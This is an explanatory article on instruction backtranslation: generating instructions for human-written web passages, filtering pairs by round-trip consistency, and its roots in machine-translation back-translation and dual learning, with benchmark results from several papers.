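# Instruction Backtranslation from Web Text and Filtering by Round-Trip Consistency

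## Instruction tuning and the idea of working backwards from an answer

Instruction backtranslation makes training data for language models from passages that people have already written, usually on web pages. A model writes the request that a passage would answer, and the two form one training example. The generated request is often poor, so some versions of the method add a test in which a second model sees only the request and tries to recover the passage. The developer keeps the examples whose recovered passages are closest to the originals. Researchers had already used this kind of round trip to filter question-answer data in 2019.

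### Predicting text and answering requests

A language model handles text as a sequence of tokens. Common words are usually one token each, and rarer words break into several. Given the tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Developers train a base model only by running it over a very large body of text and adjusting it to give more probability to the tokens that actually follow.

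Write x for the text that the model receives and y for the text that comes after it. Then p(y|x) is the probability of the whole of y given x. It is the product of the probabilities of y's tokens, each one conditional on x and on the tokens of y that precede it. Such products become tiny for a text of any length, so researchers use logarithms. The cross-entropy of y given x is the average negative log probability per token:

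cross-entropy = −(1/n) × [log p(y₁|x) + log p(y₂|x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ|x, y₁ … yₙ₋₁)]

Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy, and a lower value means the model predicted the text better. A perplexity of 8 means the model was, on average, about as uncertain as if it were picking among eight equally likely tokens.

Given the instruction "How long do the biscuits bake?", a model might assign probabilities of 0.2, 0.1, 0.8 and 0.5 to the four response tokens "About", "ten", "minutes" and the full stop. The negative natural logarithms of these probabilities are 1.61, 2.30, 0.22 and 0.69, which add up to about 4.83. Dividing by four gives a cross-entropy of 1.21 and a perplexity of about 3.3. If the instruction were "Tell me about biscuits" instead, the first two probabilities might fall to 0.01 and 0.05, which would raise the cross-entropy to 2.13 and the perplexity to 8.4. The response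 is the same, so the increase comes only from its poorer fit with the instruction.

A base model can be very good at this kind of prediction and still be of little use to someone with a question. Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, give the example of a user who types "Give me a recipe for tiramisu". A base model may continue the pattern with a request for a cake recipe instead of answering. Instruction tuning is a further round of training that corrects this. The developer collects pairs of instructions and responses and adjusts the model to lower −log p(response|instruction) across them. The loss is the same as before, but it is computed only on the response, given the instruction.

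*MAIN* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the mutual filter, uses three benchmarks that are common in work on such data. AlpacaEval gives a model 805 instructions, and a judging model, GPT-4 in this paper, compares each answer with that of a reference model, often OpenAI's older text-davinci-003. The tested model's win rate is the share of these comparisons it wins. IFEval measures whether answers meet explicit conditions that a program can check, such as a word limit. MMLU is a large set of multiple-choice questions on school, university and professional subjects, and it tests knowledge more than the ability to follow instructions.

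Results from Hewitt and colleagues suggest that instruction-response pairs teach a model less than one might expect. They compared models with an instruction-tuned Llama-2-7B on AlpacaEval, where a 50% win rate would mean equal quality. The untuned base model won 2.4% of the time, but after training on 1,030 responses with every instruction blanked out, it won 43.3%. Base models already gave an instruction's own response a higher probability than a response to a different instruction in about 80% of cases, roughly the same rate as after tuning. Pretraining seems to establish most of the link between instructions and responses, and tuning mainly makes good responses probable enough to appear.

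This suggests that getting the responses right matters most when building a dataset, but two results qualify this. Full instruction tuning still did better than training with blanked instructions on both models tested, and training only on grade-school mathematics brought Llama-2-7B to 23.7%, although those responses are a poor model for most requests.

### Where the pairs come from

Yang and colleagues describe two usual sources of these pairs. The first is people, who tend to write precise pairs, but the work is slow and costly, and the cost rises steeply with the expertise required. Banerjee, Mendes and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Human or Synthetic?* that ordinary crowdwork costs about $1.30 an example. Their figure is for preference data, where an annotator marks the better of two responses, so it is only a rough guide to the cost of writing a response from scratch.

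Specialists cost far more. One company paid at least 300 people $100 an hour to answer research-level questions that took about two hours each, according to The Information's *Mercor's Fast Growth Relies on Biggest AI Companies, Documents Show*. Each response therefore cost about $200. In October 2026, recruiters were advertising $400 an hour for attorneys, PYMNTS reported in *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). Mercor, a start-up that sells many kinds of training data, pays 30,000 contractors a total of more than $4 million a day, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

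The number of pairs a developer needs is less clear than the price. Earlier work that Hewitt and colleagues review got a base model to follow instructions with only 1,000 carefully chosen pairs. Large open recipes use far more, and only a small part of them is hand-written. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) lists the contents of the Tulu 3 tuning mix, which has 939,344 examples. Two hand-written collections, Open Assistant and No Robots, supply 7,132 and 9,500 prompts, together under 2% of the total. The rest includes older academic task sets and much synthetic data.

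The second source is synthetic data. A developer takes a list of instructions and has a model, often a stronger one than the model being trained, write the responses. This is cheap; Banerjee and colleagues put the cost of their own synthetic preference pairs at between one and two cents each. However, as Yang and colleagues note, the responses may contain errors and invented facts, and the new model is then trained on these as if they were correct.

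The gains from synthetic data may also have a ceiling. When Banerjee and colleagues spent equal sums on synthetic and human data, synthetic data matched or beat human data at every budget up to $1,000. On helpfulness tasks, though, almost all of its gains came from the first few hundred dollars. Human data kept yielding gains and overtook synthetic data for two of three base models, but only at $13,000. On summarisation, human data never caught up. They suspect that the quality of the synthetic examples sets the limit, since a single eight-billion-parameter model wrote all of them. A better generator might well raise the ceiling, but their experiment does not test that.

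A third option is to work backwards from existing text. The web is full of explanations, recipes, reviews and advice that people wrote for their own reasons, but most of it has no instruction attached. If a model writes only the instruction, the response stays human, and the developer pays to generate just a line or two of text per pair. In *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data*, Kandpal and Raffel (2025) estimate that, for 64 language models released between 2016 and 2024, paying people to write the training text from scratch would have cost 10 to 1,000 times as much as the training itself. They conclude that developers ought to compensate the writers. The money developers save by reusing web text depends on those writers not being paid.

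### The precedent in machine translation

Translation researchers had faced the same shortage years earlier. Translation systems learn from sentence pairs, which are scarce, while text in a single language is plentiful. Sennrich, Haddow and Birch (2015), in *Improving Neural Machine Translation Models with Monolingual Data*, had 4.2 million English-German pairs and 160 million German sentences with no English counterpart. To train a system that translates English into German, they used a method called back-translation. They ran 3.6 million of the German sentences through an existing German-to-English system and added the resulting pairs to the training set. Each new pair had a machine-translated English input and an authentic German output.

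Back-translated inputs, though imperfect, raised scores by 2.8 to 3.4 points of BLEU, a measure from 0 to 100 of how far a translation shares word sequences with a human reference. The simpler method of leaving the input empty, much as Hewitt and colleagues later did with instructions, gained only 0.4 to 0.5 points for a single system. With too many empty inputs, the network began to unlearn its dependence on the source sentence.

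The machine writes the input rather than the output because minimizing the loss raises p(y|x), and every token this makes more likely belongs to y. Suppose the passage about biscuits is correct but the model-written instruction is clumsy. The new model then learns to produce a correct passage in reply to a clumsy request, which few users will ever send. This wastes some of the training but makes nothing false more probable. If the instruction is fine but the response has the wrong baking time, training makes the wrong baking time more likely. Bogoychev and Sennrich (2019) write in *Domain, Translationese and Noise in Synthetic Data for Neural Machine Translation* that output-side errors "directly affect the gold labels", meaning the text that training treats as the right answer.

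The argument doesn't hold when an instruction asks for something quite different from what the passage provides, because the pair then trains the model to disregard what it was asked.

Measurements mostly support the argument. Sennrich and colleagues compared back-translations from systems that differed by 6 BLEU, and the final systems differed by only 0.6 to 0.7. Bogoychev and Sennrich tested the effect of quality on both the input and output sides. For Finnish to English, improving the system that generated the inputs by 9 BLEU improved the final system by 1.1. Improving the system that generated the outputs by 6 BLEU improved it by 2. Errors in the output therefore did nearly three times as much harm per BLEU point.

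*Understanding Back-Translation at Scale* (2018) went further and damaged the inputs by deleting some words, blanking out others and shuffling the order a little. With 24 million back-translated sentences, the damaged inputs gave an average of 33.4 BLEU, against 31.8 for the most probable translations the reverse system could find. The proposed explanation is that the cleaner inputs were too regular and made the task too easy, so the system learned less from them.

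When Bogoychev and Sennrich looked only at test sentences originally written in French, however, machine-made outputs gave higher BLEU scores than machine-made inputs on most test sets. Human raters found the two systems about equally accurate on those sentences, but rated the back-translation system more fluent, at 4.05 out of 5 against 3.60. Input quality also matters more when the reverse system is very weak. For Estonian, the two reverse systems scored only 12 and 18 BLEU, and using the better one improved the final result by 4.7 points.

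Until recently, it was unclear whether any of this still holds for large language models, which begin with a great deal of knowledge about language. *Back-Translation Still Matters* (Bathla, Singla and Singla, October 2026) tested this on a three-billion-parameter Llama model, using 1,000 sentence pairs in Odia or Swahili, 40,000 sentences of plain text in that language and 40,000 in English. The paper compares three uses of the plain text. The first is back-translation. The second is continued pretraining, in which the model practises predicting the text before it sees the pairs. The third is self-distillation, in which the model translates the text with at most one example pair in the prompt, then trains on its own translations as outputs.

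Self-distillation failed. After three rounds of training towards Odia, 99% of the model's outputs contained no Odia script. Continued pretraining helped. On test sentences from the same source as the training data, it scored 58.7 into Odia and 46.5 into Swahili on XCOMET-XXL, an automatic quality score, while back-translation scored 66.3 and 62.9. For translation into English, continued pretraining was ahead at first, but back-translation did better on 15 of 16 measures after Bathla and colleagues switched from drawing the machine-made inputs partly at random to searching for the most probable translation.

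That last step shows that input quality still matters, at least when the reverse direction is unreliable. With no sentence pairs to start from, back-translation scored 23.1 into Odia, well below the 42.1 that the model reached with the 1,000 pairs alone. These are small models and poorly covered languages. A model that writes English instructions for English web pages is much better placed, and its task is probably closer to the conditions where rough inputs did little harm, though none of these experiments tests that.

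*Self-Alignment with Instruction Backtranslation* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2023) named the method and took the idea from Sennrich and colleagues. The analogy with translation is close but not exact. A source sentence contains nearly all the content of its translation, but a one-line instruction leaves most of a long response open, so a forward model can answer it well and still write something quite unlike the original. The human-written text differs too. A sentence from a German newspaper is already the sort of text a translation system should produce, but web pages were not written as replies to chatbot users. If the passage is an advertisement, even a perfectly fitting instruction yields a pair that trains the model to write advertisements.

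## From web page to candidate pair

Menus, advertisements, comments and links usually surround the text on a web page, so the developer first has to extract a passage that could stand alone as a response. A model then writes an instruction for it.

### Choosing the passage

Li and colleagues trained their model, Humpback, on segments of web pages, which they cut using the pages' headings. They took the English part of ClueWeb, a large crawl of the web, and parsed each page's HTML. HTML headings have levels, so a page forms a tree, with subheadings under main headings and paragraphs under both. A segment is everything under one heading, including any lower-level headings and their text. Since a heading usually introduces one topic, such a segment is more likely to make sense alone than a block of fixed length.

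They kept segments of 600 to 3,000 characters, very roughly 100 to 500 words. To find repetitive text, they compared pairs of sentences within a segment by Jaccard similarity, which is the number of short word sequences that two sentences share divided by the number that occur in either. They also dropped segments written entirely in capitals and segments whose heading was empty or contained navigation text such as "forum", "quick link" or "free newsletter". They then sampled 502,133 of the remaining segments.

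Rules like these remove a lot of junk, but they do little to find text that answers a question or request. For example, a company's description of its services passes all of them if it has a proper heading and is the right length.

Chen, Guan and colleagues (2024), in *REInstruct*, were much more selective. They started from C4, a free collection of about 400 million cleaned web texts, and kept a text only if it met all of these conditions:

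- It has between 1,200 and 3,000 characters.
- Between 4 and 10 of its paragraphs open with an imperative or a present participle, such as "Apply" or "Removing", and fewer than two open in any other way.
- It contains no more than two words from a list of pronouns that includes "we", "my" and "she".
- It contains no ellipsis and none of the symbols ™, ®, #, &, * and @.
- It has at most two words in capitals and at most one question mark.

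The pronoun rule is meant to remove casual writing, and the rules on symbols and capitals are meant to remove advertising. The paragraph rule has the most influence on which texts are selected, because it picks out those that give advice or step-by-step instructions. One selected text explains how to remove scratches from windowpanes by washing the glass with soapy water, spraying it with diluted ammonia and polishing each scratch with cerium oxide. The reverse model wrote the instruction "How do I remove scratches from windowpanes?" for this text, which a real user might well type.

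Even these rules let clutter through. The windowpane text ends by recommending a glass repair company. Another selected text, on preparing for cosmetic surgery in Oregon, ends with a link to the site's next post, about dentists in Phoenix.

To test whether selection matters, Chen and colleagues built 8,000 pairs from selected texts and 8,000 from random ones, and trained a Llama-7B model on each set together with about 3,000 seed pairs. Another model rewrote the web text in both sets before training. The model trained on selected texts won 63.78% of AlpacaEval comparisons, and the one trained on random texts won 61.42%, slightly below the 61.70% from seed data alone. With 805 prompts, each figure has a standard error of about 1.7 points, so the advantage could partly be luck. But the instructions also suggest that selection helps, because those for random texts mostly covered a few kinds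 of writing task, while those for selected texts covered a range closer to the seed data.

The rules check only form, so they can accept poor texts and reject good ones. Chen and colleagues show a selected text for entrepreneurs that offers little beyond advice to stay positive and not fear failure, and a rejected text on leadership that they think would have made a good response. The leadership text also gives advice, but it fails the imperative rule because its paragraphs open with phrases such as "It's important to". A set built this way is also bound to lean heavily towards how-to articles, and a model needs to handle many other requests.

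Text that contains questions is a separate problem because it may be closer to an instruction than to a response. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *CYCLE-INSTRUCT*, consider it wasteful to discard such text. They treat any paragraph with a question mark as a source of instructions and every other paragraph as a source of responses. This rule gave them 5,178 fragments with questions and 34,822 without from a set of WikiHow articles. They acknowledge that it can fail on narrative or expository text that contains no explicit questions.

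### Writing the instruction with a reverse model

Li and colleagues trained their instruction writer by turning the seed data around. Their 3,200 seed pairs came from Open Assistant, a crowdsourced collection of chat conversations. They used only the first exchange of a conversation, only in English, and only replies that human annotators had ranked best. This reverses ordinary instruction tuning, so the model receives the response y and learns to predict the instruction x. Chen and colleagues, who trained theirs on about 3,000 pairs from the same collection, write the loss as

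L = Σ −log p(x|y), summed over the seed pairs (x, y)

In the biscuit example above, the model would receive "About ten minutes." and training would raise the probability of each token in "How long do the biscuits bake?" The training is otherwise the same, so the developer can start from the same base model and pairs, and needs no stronger model to write the instructions.

A few thousand examples are probably enough because, as Hewitt and colleagues' results suggest, the base model already links instructions with their responses to a large extent. However, the reverse model's training data differs from the web text it is later applied to. The seed responses were written to answer requests and average 1,072 characters, while the web segments were not written for that purpose and average 1,722. The reverse model was not trained on text that answers no question and cannot reject a segment, so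 it writes an instruction for every one.

The trained model generates an instruction one token at a time, using the probabilities it assigns to possible next tokens. Li and colleagues sampled with a temperature of 0.7 and a top-p of 0.9. The temperature T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At 0.7 this favours likely tokens, so a token twice as probable as another becomes about 2.7 times as probable. Top-p sampling then excludes the least likely tokens by drawing only from the smallest set whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. Chen and colleagues instead took the most probable token at every step, with a small penalty for repetition. Sampling produces more varied instructions but also more odd ones. In translation, the better choice depended on how reliable the reverse direction was, and it is unclear which is better for generating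 instructions.

One of Humpback's published examples is a passage on the history of diamond cuts. It opens with the Art Deco era, when engagement rings gained popularity and the round old European cut was the favourite. Later sections cover the Asscher cut, which Joseph Asscher invented in 1902; the baguette cut, which Cartier reintroduced in 1912; and the emerald cut, which took its standard form in the 1940s. The reverse model generated the instruction "List the most popular diamond cuts in the Art Deco era."

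This is a decent instruction that a user might send, but the passage doesn't quite answer it. The instruction calls for a list, while the passage gives several sentences of history and description for each cut, and its section on the emerald cut doesn't mention Art Deco. A model trained on this pair learns to answer a request for a list with short essays.

The second example starts from a worse passage, in which a business called Inclusive Sports Coaching describes its one-to-one programmes. The reverse model wrote an instruction of about 260 characters in the voice of an invented owner, who explains what the business does and asks what to put in materials for parents. The passage almost works as a response to this request, but it is an advertisement and doesn't recommend what to include.

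Long instructions like this one were common. Instructions averaged 352 characters across all 502,133 candidate pairs. Li and colleagues then had a model rate every pair on a five-point scale. Instructions averaged 206 characters in the 195,043 pairs that scored at least 4, and 115 in the 41,821 that scored at least 4.5. The human-written instructions in the seed data averaged 148. The average response length rose from 1,722 characters across all candidates to 1,985 in the larger selected set, then fell to 1,663 in the smaller one.

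A passage that answers a natural question plausibly needs only a short instruction, while for other passages the reverse model has to add background. But the rating model was trained on the seed pairs, so it may instead have scored instructions higher when they resembled those pairs. The published figures are also not entirely consistent. If the reported spreads are standard deviations, the averages and the spread in the set that scored 4 or more imply a spread of at least 219 characters over all candidates, but the paper reports 134. The fall from 352 to 115 is probably too large for this discrepancy to overturn, but the exact values may be unreliable.

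### Prompting a model that already follows instructions

A developer with access to a capable chat model can skip the reverse training and ask that model for the instruction. Köksal, Schick and colleagues (2023) did this in *LongForm*, a few months before Humpback. They showed OpenAI's text-davinci-003 a passage labelled as an output and, without giving any worked examples, asked, "What kind of instruction could this be the answer to?"

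The passages were 10,000 texts from C4 and the openings of 5,000 Wikipedia articles. For C4, Köksal and colleagues considered only pages whose URL had received at least three upvotes on Reddit, which they used as a rough guide to quality. This filter alone might have filled the set with news, since the most active communities contribute the most links. They therefore grouped the texts into 10,000 clusters by meaning and took the text nearest the centre of each. The C4 texts averaged 408 words and the Wikipedia openings 57.

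They also varied the instructions. Half of the prompts asked for a formal instruction, 30% for an informal message to a chatbot and 20% for a search query. They added a length hint, such as a target number of words or sentences, to 30% of the finished instructions. Because they could calculate the hint from the passage, it is easy to produce and always correct, and it makes the expected response less ambiguous.

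Prompting doesn't make an unsuitable passage suitable. In one of the paper's examples, somebody writes about loving pizza rolls, and the instruction is "Describe your favorite snack food." The instruction fits the passage well, but training on the pair teaches a language model to claim that it eats.

Köksal and colleagues report that models trained on their data beat earlier instruction-tuned models on long-form writing, with relative gains of more than 35% on unfamiliar tasks in METEOR scores, which measure word overlap with a reference text. These gains are hard to attribute to the generated instructions alone, because pairs with generated instructions made up 54% of the data. The rest came from Stack Exchange questions, WikiHow articles and academic task sets, where an instruction already existed or a template could supply one.

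The drawback of this approach is that it depends on the other model. Li and colleagues object that it amounts to distillation, in which a weaker model learns from a stronger one's output, and so does not show how to build a strong model in the first place. This is a fair objection for a frontier laboratory, but it matters less for almost everyone else, because capable models are now cheap and are used only to write the instruction.

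Many languages have neither a good chat model nor enough seed data. For these languages, Köksal, Thaler and colleagues (2024), in *MURI*, translated each document into English and asked Mixtral-8x7B, an open model, to write an English instruction after showing it a few worked examples. They then translated the instruction back into the document's language and paired it with the original document. Translated text tends to have simpler vocabulary and unidiomatic phrasing, but here those flaws appear only in the instruction.

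A Persian example shows a strength and a weakness of this method. The document describes heterotopia, the philosopher Michel Foucault's term for spaces that are somehow "other". The English instruction naturally asks for an explanation of the concept as Foucault described it. But the document uses a transliteration of "heterotopia", while the instruction translated back into Persian uses a different word. A Persian speaker would probably still understand it, and the error is in the instruction, the less harmful side of the pair. A mistake in translating the document into English could do more damage, because Mixtral would then write an instruction for something the document doesn't discuss.

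Köksal and colleagues drew about 2.63 million documents from Wikipedia and a multilingual web collection, and kept 1,718,449 of the resulting pairs, about 65%. They removed instructions in the wrong language, hateful content and near-duplicates. They also removed every instruction containing the word "summarize" or "translate", because a manual check showed that these often referred to a missing text. They left headers, footers and advertisements in the responses, and plan to remove them in future work.

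With WikiHow articles and existing task data added, the full set has 2,228,499 pairs in 200 languages, and 64% of it is in low-resource languages. However, 33 of those low-resource languages have fewer than 1,000 examples each. On open-ended generation, a model trained on the data had a win rate of 59%, against 28% for mT0, an earlier multilingual model. As with LongForm, the mixture makes it impossible to tell how much of the gain came from the generated instructions.

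### Filling in templates from real queries

*FineInstructions* (Patel, Raffel and Callison-Burch, 2026) starts from queries people have asked instead of generating them with a reverse model or a prompted chat model. Patel and colleagues gathered about 21.5 million queries from forums, search engines, chatbot logs and existing instruction sets. They removed harmful queries and any that overlapped with common benchmarks, then turned the rest into about 18 million templates by replacing specific details with descriptions of what belongs there. For example, a question about the effects of one illness becomes "what effects does [a medical or psychological condition] have?"

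A 70-billion-parameter Llama model converted the first 50,000 or so queries into templates. Patel and colleagues then trained a one-billion-parameter model on the results, which made it practical to convert all 18 million. For each template, the smaller model also described the kind of document that could fill the gaps and contain an answer.

The next task is to match documents with templates. An embedding model turns a text into a list of numbers, so that texts on related subjects get similar lists. Patel and colleagues embedded the document descriptions and trained the embedding model to place each document close to the templates that suit it. A single embedding of a long document blurs its parts together, so they computed six. One averages the whole text. The other five are weighted averages around points one sixth, two sixths and so on through the document, and the weight of a token at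 position t is proportional to

exp(−½ × ((t − c)/(0.05 × T))²)

Here c is the position of the centre and T is the length of the document. A token 0.05T from the centre has about 61% of the weight of a token at the centre, and a token 0.15T away has about 1%. Each embedding therefore retrieves templates for its own part of the text. A template counts as a possible match if its similarity to the document exceeds 0.865, a threshold the researchers chose by hand.

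A three-billion-parameter model then fills the gaps in the template and extracts an answer from the document. Humpback has to use the whole passage as the response, but this method can use part of it. The model may add a few opening words or rephrase slightly, but at least 80% of the answer must be excerpted from the document. To save computation, the model writes only the beginning and end of a long excerpt, and an ordinary program copies the middle. The model can also return nothing when the template doesn't suit the document, which Humpback's reverse model can't do. A separate judging model then scores each pair from 1 to 5 for how well the answer addresses the query, and the method keeps only pairs that score at least 4.

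On one large web corpus, the procedure produced about 1.08 billion pairs from 4.3 million templates, and no template accounted for more than 0.09% of them. The pairs are less varied than the number of templates suggests. About half of the instructions came from templates derived from a single collection of search queries, and another 27% from questions on Reddit. By an automatic classification, only 6.4% of the instructions asked for a task, such as writing a critique, rather than a factual answer.

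With this many pairs, Patel and colleagues could go beyond instruction tuning and train models from scratch on the pairs alone, in place of ordinary web text. In each comparison, the models had 1.8 billion parameters and trained on the same number of tokens derived from the same documents. For every document, the researchers kept only as many pairs as fitted within its original token count, about three on average. They ran the experiment with four passes over a corpus of about 23 billion tokens, and with one pass over a corpus of about 300 billion tokens.

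The other methods in the comparison also transform the documents. Instruction Pre-Training adds questions and answers to them, WRAP rephrases them, and Nemotron-CC mixes rephrasing, questions and lists of facts. "Q&A" is only the question-and-answer part of Nemotron-CC. MixEval is the percentage of academic benchmark questions answered correctly, and MT-Bench-101 is a judge's score out of ten on open-ended requests. The last column shows how often the AlpacaEval judge preferred the FineInstructions model to the model in that row.

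| Corpus | Training data | MixEval | MixEval-Hard | MT-Bench-101 | FineInstructions' win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 billion tokens | Original documents | 17.8 | 14.0 | 1.9 | 73.6% |
| | Instruction Pre-Training | 19.8 | 16.7 | 2.4 | 68.2% |
| | FineInstructions | 31.7 | 19.2 | 2.8 | – |
| 300 billion tokens | Original documents | 24.0 | 17.1 | 3.5 | 63.6% |
| | WRAP | 22.8 | 18.4 | 3.6 | 65.1% |
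| | Q&A | 27.1 | 18.9 | 3.4 | 76.1% |
| | Nemotron-CC | 24.5 | 16.7 | 3.6 | 65.9% |
| | FineInstructions | 33.0 | 21.8 | 3.9 | – |

FineInstructions scores highest on every measure in both halves of the table. It is harder to say what the models gained. Patel and colleagues argue that the format helps a model absorb knowledge, but the detailed scores on the larger corpus suggest that much of the improvement is in using that knowledge. On TriviaQA, the largest component of MixEval and mostly a test of factual recall, the FineInstructions model scored 20.9% and the model trained on the original documents scored 20.4%. On MMLU, where guessing among four options would give about 25%, they scored 45.2% and 28.0%. The second model may have learned facts that it could not use to answer multiple-choice questions. On the smaller corpus, the FineInstructions model was also much better at recall, scoring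 13.2% on TriviaQA against 3.2%.

The comparison includes no model that was trained on ordinary documents and then instruction-tuned, as a developer would normally do before using one. The advantage over the other synthetic methods is better evidence for the templates, because the models in those comparisons were also trained on transformed text, some of it in question-and-answer form. That advantage also held on most measures at 300 million and seven billion parameters.

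The judging step made less difference than the rest of the procedure. On the larger corpus, a model trained on judged pairs beat one trained on unjudged pairs in 61.4% of AlpacaEval comparisons, but on the smaller corpus it won only 46.5%.

### Instructions that leave the response open

The most common complaint about generated instructions is that they are too vague. Yang and colleagues give two examples from news stories. For a story about a shooting, a baseline method generated an instruction to write a brief article about the shooting. Their own reverse model, trained in alternation with a forward model, generated an instruction to give details about the victim, the shooter and the events around the attack. For a story about a wave of car burglaries in the suburbs, the baseline instruction was to summarize events in suburban areas, with no mention of the burglaries.

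A vague instruction is a problem because it could train the model to invent facts, even when the response is entirely true. Thousands of different articles could fit a request for a summary of suburban events, but training raises the probability of this particular one, with its streets, dates and number of stolen cars. The instruction supplies none of those details, so the forward model can reduce its loss only by memorising them or by becoming more likely to produce details of that kind without any basis. None of the papers here measures how large this effect is.

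The better instructions in these two cases only partly solve the problem. A request for details about the victim and the shooter specifies what to cover but doesn't identify either person. An instruction would have to contain most of the response's facts to determine it fully, and few users write that way. This is one reason not to treat every long instruction as bad. The instruction for the coaching business was long because it included the business's name and a description of its clients, which the model could not have known otherwise.

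How much vagueness matters also depends on what the model's pretraining data covered. One LongForm passage describes the second African qualifying round for the 2006 World Cup, and its instruction is to explain the qualification process. That is too broad, since Africa was only one of several regions. But the pretraining data may well have covered the tournament, while it is unlikely to have included much about burglaries in one suburb.

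Two examples chosen by the method's developers can't show how common the fault is. In a larger comparison by Yang and colleagues, GPT-4 saw 1,000 web passages, each with one instruction from their reverse model and one from another method. GPT-4 preferred the reverse model's instructions to Humpback's 69.3% of the time and to LongForm's 81.6%. This suggests that methods of writing instructions differ a great deal in quality. But the prompt asked GPT-4 to consider alignment, logical consistency and fluency together, so the result doesn't isolate vagueness.

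Templates don't remove the fault either. One of the documents in FineInstructions is a message to a mailing list for people with diabetes, in which the writers argue about how often to floss. The procedure matched it with the template about medical conditions and produced "what effects does diabetes have?" The answer, copied from the message with its spelling mistakes, mentions gum disease, dry mouth, tooth decay and tooth loss. Although the instruction came from a real query, it is too broad for the text, because somebody who asked that question would expect to hear about far more than teeth.

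Other instructions are incomplete because they make sense only to a reader who has the source document. Patel and colleagues cite "What club does Helen like?" as typical of earlier synthetic data. The "summarize" and "translate" instructions deleted from MURI had the same defect.

In other cases the response doesn't contain enough information to recover the request. A reader who sees only "About ten minutes." can't tell that the question was about biscuits. Shen and colleagues found this problem in Dolly, a collection of about 15,000 instruction-response pairs covering many kinds of task. One response lists seven animals, each with its number of legs. The original instruction was to classify each of the named animals as having two or four legs. A reverse model trained on seed data instead generated "Write a program that prints the number of legs of a given animal." This keeps the topic but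 changes the task, so a model trained on the pair would learn to answer a request for code with a list. When the response was brief advice on using tins to shield seedlings from snails, however, the generated instruction matched the original word for word.

Shen and colleagues believe that backtranslation did badly on Dolly because its tasks are so varied. They trained Llama-3.1-8B on data from six versions of the method, which differed in how they chose seed pairs and how many they used. Averaged over four benchmarks, the six models scored between 45.6 and 48.0, and the untuned model scored 47.1. Training on all the original pairs gave 53.5. On WikiHow articles, where most responses are plain advice, the same six versions scored between 48.0 and 49.6.

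Their own method, in which two models train on each other's output, didn't recover the animal question either. After one round it produced an instruction to extract nouns and verbs from a sentence. After two rounds it produced an instruction to classify a list of words as nouns or verbs, which is at least a classification task but doesn't mention legs.

A simple relevance check would not have identified Dolly as the difficult case. Shen and colleagues asked GPT-4o mini to rate, from 0 to 10, how relevant the question was to the answer in 500 generated pairs from each method. The six versions of backtranslation averaged between 9.15 and 9.54 on Dolly, and between 8.39 and 8.64 on Open Assistant conversations, where training on the generated pairs helped more.

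## Training the forward and reverse models on each other's output

Li et al. train the reverse model once, on seed pairs, and apply it unchanged to every web page. Yang et al. and Shen et al. instead alternate between training a reverse model and a forward model, each on text the other has generated. This idea also comes from machine translation.

### Dual learning in translation

*Dual Learning for Machine Translation* (Xia, He et al., 2016) describes the method as a game between two people who share no language. An English speaker sends a sentence s through an English-to-French model. The French speaker who receives the translation m can judge whether it is natural French, but not whether it is correct, because she never sees s. She sends m back through a French-to-English model, and the English speaker checks whether the result matches s.

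In training, a French language model takes the French speaker's place, and the translation m earns the reward

r = α log p(m) + (1 − α) log p(s|m)

The first term measures how natural m is as French. The second measures how probable the original sentence is under the French-to-English model, given m. Xia and colleagues set α to 0.005, so the second term has nearly all the weight.

The French-to-English model is trained to recover the original sentence s by raising p(s|m), as in back-translation. The English-to-French model has no known target, so it learns by reinforcement learning. It proposes two translations, and training shifts probability towards the one with the higher reward. Dual learning improves both models in the round trip, whereas back-translation improves only the second.

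With a tenth of a corpus of 12 million sentence pairs, dual learning scored 27.5 BLEU from French to English, while back-translation scored 23.2. A standard system needed all 12 million pairs to match dual learning's score. In *Dual Learning* (2020), a later study of English and German, the advantage over back-translation was smaller, at 1.8 points in one direction and 0.9 in the other.

Dual learning improved the round trip far more than the translations. Xia and colleagues translated English test sentences into French and back, then compared the results with the originals. After dual learning, the models that had a tenth of the pairs scored 48.9 BLEU, while standard models with all the pairs scored 39.9. Yet the standard models were 1.2 points better from English to French and equally good from French to English. *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity* (2026)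 reports a similar mismatch in the internal representations of neural networks, where round-trip agreement could be high when two representations matched poorly and low when they matched well.

Xia and colleagues suggested that question answering and question generation could form the same kind of loop. Shen and colleagues write the objective for instructions and responses as a cycle-consistency loss. Let ŷ be the forward model's response to an instruction x, and x̂ the reverse model's instruction for a response y. Then

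cycle loss = average over instructions of −log p(x|ŷ) + average over responses of −log p(y|x̂)

The first term measures how well the reverse model can recover an instruction from the forward model's response to it. The second measures how well the forward model can recover a response, such as a web passage, from the instruction the reverse model generates for it.

The loss can be low only if the intermediate text carries enough information to reconstruct the original. *Cycle-Consistent Search* (2026) states this assumption explicitly when applying the same idea to search agents. A one-line instruction carries too little information to reconstruct a 300-word article, so the second term stays well above zero even for an ideal instruction, and part of it reflects only how predictable the article is.

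### MAIN's alternating algorithm

Yang and colleagues begin with 3,200 seed pairs and two copies of one base model. One copy becomes the forward model and the other the reverse model. Each round then has six steps:

1. The reverse model writes an instruction x̂ for every seed response y.
2. The developer adds the new pairs (x̂, y) to the seed pairs (x, y).
3. The forward model trains on this combined set for one epoch, meaning one pass through the data, and learns to produce y.
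4. The updated forward model writes a response ŷ to every seed instruction x.
5. The developer adds the pairs (ŷ, x) to the seed pairs turned around, (y, x).
6. The reverse model trains on this set for one epoch and learns to produce x.

The next round starts with both updated models. After the last round, the reverse model writes instructions for about 502,000 web segments, and the two models together filter the results.

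The published algorithm lists the web text among its inputs, but none of its steps uses it. The models learn only from the 3,200 seed pairs, so the loop, unlike dual learning in translation, adds no new human writing. Instead, it varies the inputs by pairing each human response with a second instruction for the forward model, and each human instruction with a second response for the reverse model.

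As in back-translation, the target is always human-written, so a bad x̂ or ŷ affects only an input. Without this protection, models trained on their own output can deteriorate quickly. In *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026), a code model trained repeatedly on its own programs went from solving 45.1% of the problems in HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, to 29.3% after one round and 4.9% after five. Keeping only the programs that compiled raised the final figure to 10.4%.

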